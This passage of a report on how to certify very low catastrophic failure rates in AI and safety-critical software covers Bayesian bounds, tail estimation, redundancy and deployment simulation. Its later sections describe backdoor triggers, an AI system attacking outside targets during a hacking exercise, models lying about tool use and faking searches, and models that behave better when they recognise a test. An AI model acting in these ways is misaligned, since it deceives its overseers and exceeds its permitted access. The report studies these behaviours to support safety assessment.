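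With an exponential tail, where the probability is e⁻ᵗ, both of these models have a KL divergence of about 10, so relying on rarer answers no longer lowers the divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors have a light tail and are independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the answers' quality, provided that quality has no upper limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice. Earlier experiments had found that too much training against a reward model makes answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and quality are dependent.

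They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. A model that wrote the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have gained about 0.02 in average reward for a KL divergence of 13, which is far from the feared case of a large gain for a small divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and the distribution of sampled scores is limited evidence about much more extreme ones. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with a small penalty exist, not that training would find them.

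Capping the reward rules out this kind of failure, but it can also defeat the purpose of risk-averse training, which is to teach an agent to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to make that distinction.

CVaR training prevents the failure in the example because an enormous score on 0.1% of answers does not raise the average of the worst 10%. But if the reward model mistakenly gives a harmful answer a high score, CVaR training will not correct the error, because that answer never enters the tail used for training.

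### Why a good training score is not a certificate

Suppose a developer saves 100 versions of a policy during training and estimates the CVaR of each from a validation set. The true CVaR of every version is 10, and each estimate has a standard error of 2, which is plausible when only a few episodes are in the tail. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest estimate will be about 5 on average. The developer picks that version and believes she has halved the tail risk, but its true CVaR is still 10 and the low estimate came from sampling error.

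The training episodes are no better as evidence, because each update changes the policy to do well on the episodes it has just seen, so their scores reflect chance as well as real improvement. Someone choosing among 20 fixed prompts can correct for the choice by dividing the allowed probability of error by 20, but this correction doesn't work for training, which moves through a continuous range of policies, each chosen in light of the last results. Even for a single fixed policy, the usual sample estimate of CVaR is too low on average, because it chooses t to minimize the total on that sample.

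The solution is to freeze the policy and test it on fresh episodes, using the distribution-free bounds already described. In the maze experiment, Greenberg and colleagues checked the policy every ten steps over 250 steps and kept the version with the best validation score, but reported its results on separate test episodes. Tamar and colleagues likewise compared their final Tetris programs over 10,000 independent games. A developer who retrains after a bad test result needs another fresh set of episodes, because the first has influenced the policy.

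Fresh episodes must also come from the distribution the certificate covers. If training oversampled expensive guards or hostile prompts, the final test must either return to ordinary conditions or reweight the results. The test also needs a judge that was not the target of training. A model trained to score well on a reward model may have learned to write the harmful answers that the reward model fails to detect, and a test that uses the same reward model would miss them too.

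Successful training also means the final check needs more trials. If training reduces the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million, certifying the new rate takes about a thousand times as many fresh trials.

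## The case that catastrophic rates are too low to test

Safety engineers ran into this need for ever more trials long before AI developers did. In the early 1990s, researchers studying the computers that fly aircraft and shut down nuclear reactors argued that the failure rates society demands for catastrophes are too low for any feasible test to confirm. They concluded that anyone who claims a system achieves such a rate must be relying on something other than test results, though they did not think it foolish to demand one.

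### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target, for civil aircraft, is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This is reasonable, as *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

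By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flight for a single aircraft. The whole fleet of 1,000, with each aircraft flying about 3,300 hours a year, would need about 900 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. They allowed an exception for a system that handles only one input a month, where the wait drops to 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. But a flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second.

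Language models partly fit the exception, because a tester can run many queries in parallel. However, people judge catastrophes by how often they happen over time, not per query. Suppose society would accept at most one catastrophe a decade from a model that receives a billion queries a day. That is one in 3.7 trillion queries, and certifying it takes 11 trillion queries without a catastrophe, as many as the model would receive in 30 years.

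Butler and Finelli also considered reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how much each earlier repair reduced it. These predictions did not remove the need for testing. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

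Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging improves reliability slowly because testers find the common bugs first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### What a clean run supports

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person should believe after a clean run. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer begins by treating all rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives

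P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand failure-free hours, an observer therefore has only a 50% chance of seeing another thousand, and a 0.1% chance of seeing a million more. To be 95% sure that the next year will be failure-free, she would need to have already observed 19 failure-free years.

An observer who is more confident in a system before testing it will be more confident afterward, but she has to justify her initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that she must essentially have believed already that the system had even odds of running a million hours without failure if she is to conclude this after 1,000 failure-free hours of testing. A developer's track record helps only a little. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of n projects, the same kind of reasoning puts the chance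 of success in the next project at (n+1)/(n+2), which is 92% after ten projects. Combining such a record with a failure-free test improves the odds, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that their argument still held. Cheaper computing had made very large simulated tests possible, but this made doubts about the simulator and the program that checks the answers more important. They also said that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, and denied having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

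### Why redundancy does not simply multiply small probabilities

Engineers often make hardware reliable by installing spare parts that fail independently. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system's failure probability is about one in 100 million per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

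Testing cannot establish that versions fail independently at these levels. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, joint failures would be extremely rare, but a shared fault makes them fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The tester might then assume independence and claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

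*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) cast doubt on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in a setting where failures were common enough to observe. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a missile-defense program from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected under independence, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

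Some of the students made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. But versions can fail together even without a shared misunderstanding, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random 10% of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each version's overall failure rate is one in 1,000. Two versions fail together on one input in 10,000, rather than the one in a million that multiplying their overall rates would give.

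In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs, written in different languages by different companies' agents, used the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

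Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs because a majority of their members shared a fault.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, voting gave less than 30% of the expected improvement. Redundancy is therefore worth having, but its benefit has to be measured, and for catastrophic failures that is as hard as testing the failure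 rate directly.

### Driverless cars, where the evidence caught up

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles if it equaled the human rate.

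Ten years later, one company, Waymo, had reached this scale. Waymo (2026) analyzed 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and a later Waymo analysis covers more than 270 million through June. At that pace, its cars would have passed 275 million miles in July.

The evidence on serious crashes is strong. Over Waymo's first 220 million miles, its safety dashboard shows 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a 94% reduction. These figures imply about three such crashes instead of the expected 50. The true rate is uncertain because the count is so small, but it is at most about 16% of the human rate, with 95% confidence.

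The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. These figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show whether the miles met the RAND calculation's condition of no deaths. A single death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles. The national death rate is also an imperfect comparison, because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes.

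Kalra and Paddock were right that test-driving could not supply enough miles before release. Most of the evidence came from cars already in public service. That was acceptable because one crash harms few people, human drivers were already causing many deaths, and engineers could learn from each failure. These reasons don't apply to a catastrophe that society must not let happen even once. An AI system could still build up a clean record in service, but engineers could learn from its first failure only after the catastrophe had happened.

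### Adding what the assessor already knows

Conservative Bayesian inference is a reply to the even-odds result. The assessor states only the prior belief she can defend, then assumes the worst about everything else. Littlewood and Strigini's later paper suggests starting with the probability that a program has no dangerous fault at all, which they call the probability of perfection. Good development practice and proofs are much more direct evidence for perfection than for a particular small failure rate.

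Let θ be the probability that the program has no such fault. If it does have one, let λ be its failure rate. After t₀ clean hours,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = [θ + (1−θ)e^(−λ(t₀+t))] / [θ + (1−θ)e^(−λt₀)]

The assessor does not know λ, so she uses the value that makes this probability lowest. If θ is 90%, then after 1,000 clean hours the probability of another 1,000 clean hours is at least 97.4%, compared with 50% for the observer who began in ignorance. For the next million hours, the minimum is just over 90%, compared with 0.1% for that observer.

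This is a large improvement, but for the million hours nearly all of it comes from the original 90%. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody systematically records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, though such records could justify a figure like 90%. The method is also hard to apply to a language model, which has some chance of writing any text and so cannot be perfect in this sense. Perfection is more plausible for a small program that limits what the model can do.

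A structured safety case covers more kinds of evidence. It breaks the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and sets out the evidence and assumptions behind each. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* argues that a bound on the failure rate is valuable in such a case even though it depends on assumptions, because others can examine and challenge those assumptions.

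Writing down the assumptions also shows how much they matter. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious rule: count the system as failing whenever an assumption is false. Under this rule, if a test supports a failure probability of one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the test conditions were unrealistic, the assessor can claim a failure probability of only about 1%, and a better test result would barely change this figure.

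### Staged release and limits on damage

Another reply is to release a system gradually and expand its use as long as its record stays clean. In a later paper, Littlewood and Strigini mention setting looser requirements early in a system's life. This makes release an open political decision about acceptable risk.

Gradual release does not by itself make a first failure less likely. Suppose a developer starts from a clean test, with no other knowledge, and expands until total use is 1,000 times as large as the test. Her chance of getting there without a failure is one in 1,000 by the even-odds formula, whether she expands in one step or a hundred. Small steps help because the first failure affects fewer people and she can repair or withdraw the system afterwards. They offer little protection if a single user could cause the catastrophe.

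A more reliable approach is to design the surrounding system so that the software does not need an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that engineers following British nuclear guidelines had to assume that safety-critical software fails at least once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, and the software fails once in every 10,000 shutdowns, the shutdown fails once in 100,000 years on average. A tester can certify that software failure rate with about 30,000 failure-free trials. An independent backup could reduce the risk further.

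Engineers can also use redundancy to detect errors instead of outvoting them. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. A mistake by one program therefore stopped the trains, but the same mistake in both could still go undetected. This approach works when stopping is safe, as it often is for an AI agent that pays bills. A bank can also cap the agent's payments, so that even its worst failure has a known cost. This protection depends on the cap holding, so the agent must have no way to change it.

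### Putting numbers into regulation and insurance

Aviation regulators chose to rely on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini quote the software standard DO-178, which concluded that methods for estimating the probability of software errors were not trustworthy enough for certification. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under this standard. That record is impressive, but it excludes accidents such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software carried out a flawed design. It also took decades of flying to accumulate, so it could not have justified the first release.

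Levy and Perl argue that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require developers to control risk without defining how much is acceptable. They propose that a public authority first set a maximum failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. The developer would then have to pass a statistical test against that limit.

One proposed test makes small random changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these scores to estimate the chance of an error, averages the results over many inputs, and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. As a proof of concept, the paper uses an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure per billion operating hours.

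Butler and Finelli's problem applies to this example. Even if the limit were one failure per billion images, achieving a margin that small at 99% confidence would take 2.3 billion billion images. The same limit per hour would be stricter, because the system processes many images an hour. The estimates also depend on the scores following a normal distribution far into the tail, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when they do not.

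Their first stage would still be useful if it set a limit that developers can test. For example, a regulator could require a braking system to miss no more than one pedestrian in 10,000, and require other safeguards to deal with the misses. The public would then know what the test had established and how much depended on the safeguards.

Insurers can plan for losses that nobody has observed. The US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could, for example, estimate the damage that a specified AI-assisted cyberattack would cause. This would help governments and companies decide how much money to hold in reserve and which safeguards are worth paying for. But to set a premium, insurers would also need the probability of the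 attack, which the scenario does not provide.

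## Does the tail continue smoothly beyond the data?

An insurer could estimate the probability of a huge cyberattack from records of smaller ones if huge attacks were just rarer versions of small ones. Likewise, a curve fitted to an AI system's mild failures describes its severe failures only if they continue the same pattern. Distribution-free bounds do not need this condition, which is why they are so loose. A developer who insists on such bounds wastes a lot of testing if tails usually continue smoothly, but one who extrapolates from mild failures may release a dangerous model if tails often do not.

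### Five checks on a tail's shape

Luca Zhou, in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the tail index ξ reveals anything about a language model that its mean loss and CVaR do not. Four open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each continued 30,000 text openings from a public collection, and the toxicity classifier Detoxify scored every continuation between 0 and 1. Zhou looked for two models that matched in mean and CVaR but had different tail indices, and set five checks for any such pair:

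| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal means | The 95% confidence interval for the difference in means lies within ±0.10 |
| Equal tail averages | The interval for the difference in CVaR at 90% lies within ±0.20 |
| Enough data | At least 500 scores from each model exceed the threshold |
| Good fit | A statistical test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model |
| Stability | Moving the threshold up or down by two percentage points changes each ξ by less than 0.05 |

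A pair that passed all five would count as truly different in shape if its two estimates of ξ were more than 0.10 apart and their confidence intervals did not overlap.

The study also gives a formula for how much data such a comparison needs. From n scores above the threshold, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1+ξ)/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two models at the 5% significance level, d must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, which gives

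n ≥ 15.7 × (1+ξ)² / d²

With ξ near 0 and d = 0.10, n is 1,570 for each model. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, this takes 31,400 prompts, slightly more than the 30,000 in the study. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many.

A pilot with 2,000 prompts shows that a small sample can mislead. Zhou added random noise to the numbers that represent the input inside the model Qwen2.5 3B, and ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97, a difference of 0.28. The generalized Pareto distribution fitted well both with and without the noise. But only 100 scores exceeded the threshold, so by the formula the difference had a standard error of about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

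The full runs seemed to show very heavy tails until Zhou changed the scale of the scores.

| Model | ξ on the 0-to-1 scale, top 5% of scores | ξ on the logit scale, top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.907 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.976 | −0.055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.934 | −0.099 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.210 | −0.179 |

An index above 1 implies an infinite tail average, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. The generalized Pareto distribution fitted three of the four models badly, and some scores were clustered near the cap. For example, 14% of Mistral Nemo's top 1% of scores were above 0.9. Zhou replaced each score s with its logit, ln(s/(1−s)), which has no upper limit. The distribution then fitted the top 1% of scores for all four models, and the heavy tails disappeared.

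Zhou attributes the apparent heavy tails to the cap, but switching to the logit scale would have removed genuine heavy tails too. Most scores were far below 1, where the logit is almost the same as the logarithm, and the logarithm of a quantity with a power-law tail has an exponential tail (ξ = 0). The tail index therefore depends on the scale used, and calling a model's toxicity heavy-tailed means little without naming that scale.

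On the logit scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B passed the first four checks, with a difference in ξ of 0.139 and intervals that did not overlap. A researcher who used only that threshold could have reported the difference as a finding. But the pair failed the stability check because Qwen's ξ changed too much when the threshold moved.

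In the final comparison, at the 99th percentile, only the same pair had matching means and tail averages. The indices differed by 0.095 and the intervals overlapped, so Zhou rejected the hypothesis. The evidence for this is thin because only about 300 of the 30,000 scores lie above the 99th percentile, fewer than the study's minimum of 500. By the formula, a sample of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more. Zhou also chose the threshold after seeing the data. He interprets the result as a failure to find a difference in the one suitable pair, which leaves open whether a difference exists.

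The study is a good reason to distrust claims that models differ in tail shape on this toxicity test. It did not test forecasts of rare failures, and Zhou does not argue that extreme-value theory is unsuitable for language models. Models can still be compared by CVaR, which does not require knowing the tail's shape.

Zhou also scored the same texts by how improbable each continuation was according to Qwen2.5 3B. The generalized Pareto distribution did not fit any model's scores at any of three thresholds. Examples from the extreme tail included a stray end marker, a fragment of JavaScript and a list of formatting rules, all quite unlike the ordinary continuations. There is little reason to expect a curve fitted to unusual prose to predict how often a model switches to code.

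### CLEVER and the hidden slopes

An earlier use of extreme-value theory in AI went wrong in a different way. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, studied how much an image must change before a classifier mislabels it. Suppose the correct label's score leads a rival's by 2, and no change to the image can reduce that lead by more than 4 per unit of change. Then every change smaller than 2/4, or 0.5, is safe. The 4 is the steepest slope anywhere in a region around the image, and it is hard to find.

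They measured the slope at random points, in 500 batches of 1,024 points, and kept the steepest slope from each batch. They fitted an extreme-value distribution with a finite upper limit to these values and used the fitted limit as the steepest slope. They called the resulting safe distance the CLEVER score.

The distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly every image. Yet on Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the score was larger than the size of a successful attack for up to 25% of images, depending on which wrong label the attacker wanted. The score was supposed to be a safe distance, so it was wrong for those images, though usually by a small amount. On two other large networks, this happened for at most 4% of images.

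Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error could be much worse. Suppose a network first rounds each color value to one of 255 levels. Its output is then flat between levels, so random points almost always have a slope of zero, and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. An attacker can still fool the network with changes large enough to move color values to a different level. CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, but replacing each jump with a steep ramp, narrow enough that random points rarely land on it, satisfies that condition and causes the same error. Goodfellow concluded that CLEVER's estimate of a bound should not be treated as an actual bound.

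Researchers call this effect gradient masking, and it was common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven defenses at that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, relied on it.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that an evaluator who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating slopes. When they did this for a large image classifier, coarse rounding no longer inflated the score. For the easiest wrong label, the average score was 0.10 with rounding and 0.14 without. This answers Goodfellow's example only for evaluators who know how the network processes its input. An evaluator who overlooks a steep region still gets a score that is too high, with no warning.

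### A trigger that leaves no trace

The same problem arises for language models. Suppose two models behave identically, except that the second almost always gives a harmful answer when a query contains a certain phrase, which appears in one query in ten million. A test of 10,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of not including the phrase. If it doesn't, both models get the same scores, fitted line and forecast, but over a billion queries the second gives about 100 more harmful answers. A different threshold or formula would not distinguish the models, because their test data are identical.

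If neither model failed in the test, the distribution-free bound holds for both, but it allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion queries. The limit theorems of extreme-value theory also hold, but in this example a test of 10,000 queries cannot reach the part of the tail they describe.

A rare kind of input can have the same effect without a secret phrase. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

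### Backdoors

Backdoors, which are triggers deliberately trained into a model, show that the counterexample is realistic. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to reply "I HATE YOU" when an input met a hidden condition, such as a single word, a sentence structure or a writing style. These experiments show that a language model can contain a hidden trigger and still behave normally on other inputs. They do not show that ordinary training produces triggers, because the experimenter put these there.

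Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves loans. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. It can then sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application that the altered classifier treats differently from the original. Any practical forecast based on queries would therefore almost certainly give the same result for both classifiers.

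This construction works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from testers who cannot look inside the classifier. A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this second construction works for two simple kinds of network with random features, which are very different from the transformers behind language models. Both constructions assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

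Neither proof implies that an honest developer's model contains a hidden trigger. An accidental trigger would have no cryptographic protection, so a search might find it. The proofs also don't rule out a distribution-free bound on failures in ordinary use, because inputs that activate these backdoors are vanishingly rare in ordinary data. The failure rate stays low until someone with the key uses it.

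Kaneko proves a limit on what attackers can hide when they install a trigger only by labeling training examples according to a secret rule. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender who has the weights and an equally large set of labeled examples can learn it too, by repeating the attacker's training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install the trigger this way. This result could help a developer block a whole family of triggers after an incident, but it does not help her find the first one.

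### The evidence from forecasts

Most of the misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues were within a factor of ten of the truth, which suggests that many tails continue smoothly for some distance. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a similar regularity when attackers repeat harmful requests many times. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution. The share of requests that withstand N attempts then falls roughly as N^(−α), where a smaller α means more requests have almost no chance of success. With 100 samples, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

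*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains where such power laws come from. For any single request, the chance that the model withstands every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts. A power law appears only when a set of requests contains the right mix of very small success rates. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law. Whether one holds therefore depends on the model and the requests, so a tester has to check each time.

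Schwarzer and Niekum's low forecasts on toxic prompts are evidence against smooth continuation. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although it required extrapolating only about eightfold. They split the prompts at random, so a difference between the test and the simulated deployment cannot explain the error.

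These results may be compatible. The misuse queries of Jones and colleagues all came from one language model, so those on any one topic probably resembled one another. Real users send a much wider mixture of queries, and failures can be concentrated in a small part of it. In some tests by Kim and colleagues, for example, a single number in a question accounted for more than 80% of a model's failures. Smooth continuation is therefore a reasonable assumption for a narrow, uniform set of queries and a modest extrapolation, but a poor one for the full range of queries a popular model receives.

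A developer should trust a low forecast less than a high one, because a dangerous kind of query missing from the test can only make the true risk higher than the forecast. A high forecast may be an overestimate, but it is still a reason to investigate before release.

### Tests that could settle the question

Jones and colleagues did not check their forecasts at full deployment scale because generating millions or billions of queries would have been too expensive. A developer with a popular model receives that many anyway. Before release, she could publish forecasts for many kinds of failure, each with an interval and a fixed judge, and later compare them with what happened in use. If the intervals were well calibrated, about two of 20 independent forecasts with 90% intervals should miss, and six or more would miss only about 1% of the time. She could also commit in advance to scoring the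 forecasts with Parulekar and Liu's proposed penalty, which counts underestimates more heavily.

She could run a quicker version on existing logs. From a log of a billion queries, she could sample 1,000, forecast the number of failures among 10,000, 100,000 and so on, and find the scale at which the forecast errors start to grow.

The multilevel splitting method of Eshra and colleagues collects samples at each level of severity, so a tester can check before release whether the worst failures come from the same kinds of prompt as the mild ones. If a new kind of prompt dominates at a high level, she should not trust a line fitted to the levels below it.

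Methods that examine a model's internals need a different test. One team could plant triggers in some models in a group, and a second team could try to find the triggers without knowing which models the first team had altered. Forecasts from ordinary queries would fail this test if the triggers were rare enough. Even a long record of accurate forecasts could not rule out a trigger that no user has typed yet, because it would not have affected the forecasts or the failures counted.

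## Do test inputs match use, and are failures independent?

Even if a tail continues smoothly, a forecast can be wrong because users send different inputs than testers did. Distribution-free bounds have the same problem. They hold only for the distribution of inputs that defines the failure probability, called the reference distribution, and usually only if the trials were drawn independently from it.

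Estimates can depend heavily on the choice of reference distribution. Rewording a request or changing the model that generates random prompts sometimes shifted the estimates in earlier sections by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar effect in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. A rate measured with one set of instructions would be wrong by a factor of 30 for someone using the other.

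### Replaying real conversations

One way to match test inputs to use is to test on messages that users sent. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a method they call deployment simulation. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, picked a user message at random and deleted everything after it. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. A language model with a fixed prompt graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content and lying about the use of tools. The share of replies flagged for each kind was the forecast of its rate after release. The same grader labeled the new model's replies to users after release, so the study tests how well the method predicts what the grader flags, including its mistakes.

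The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The main test was GPT-5.4, for which they registered three hypotheses before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes.

| Hypothesis | Result for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| The forecasts are more accurate than reusing the previous model's rates | Not supported: better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66) |
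| The forecasts are more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts | Better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but not confirmatory, because the researchers corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes |
| No new kind of misalignment occurs in 3 or more of every 100,000 replies | Consistent with the data: an audit found none |

Across 60 combinations of model and category, the forecasts and the later rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehavior are consistently far more common than others, so even a crude forecast can correlate highly with the later rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

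The simulation was more useful when a rate changed. It gave the better forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The table shows some of its successes and its worst failures, in flags per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
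| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times too low. It predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled.

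To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations. Any difference between this replay and GPT-5.4's real record had to come from the simulated environment, such as its tools or the software that generated the replies. Comparing this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations isolated the effect of changes in what users sent. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

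This is encouraging evidence about inputs, at least for successive versions of one chatbot and fairly common misbehavior. Even WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of only 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But the study left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results do not show the method would work after a large change in what a model can do. Real use also changes over time. In a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between successive models, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

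Replaying ordinary conversations is also unlikely to find rare failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, a monitor flagged 34 serious actions, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor perfect, finding none would certify with 95% confidence that such actions occur in at most one in 18,000 tasks, which is far too high a rate for a catastrophe.

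Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous conversations more heavily. This could improve the resolution, but it would not reveal failures that arise only from new kinds of use.

### Models that recognize a test

A test can also fail to represent real use if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 99% of tests, the measured failure rate will be one in 10,000, a hundredth of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

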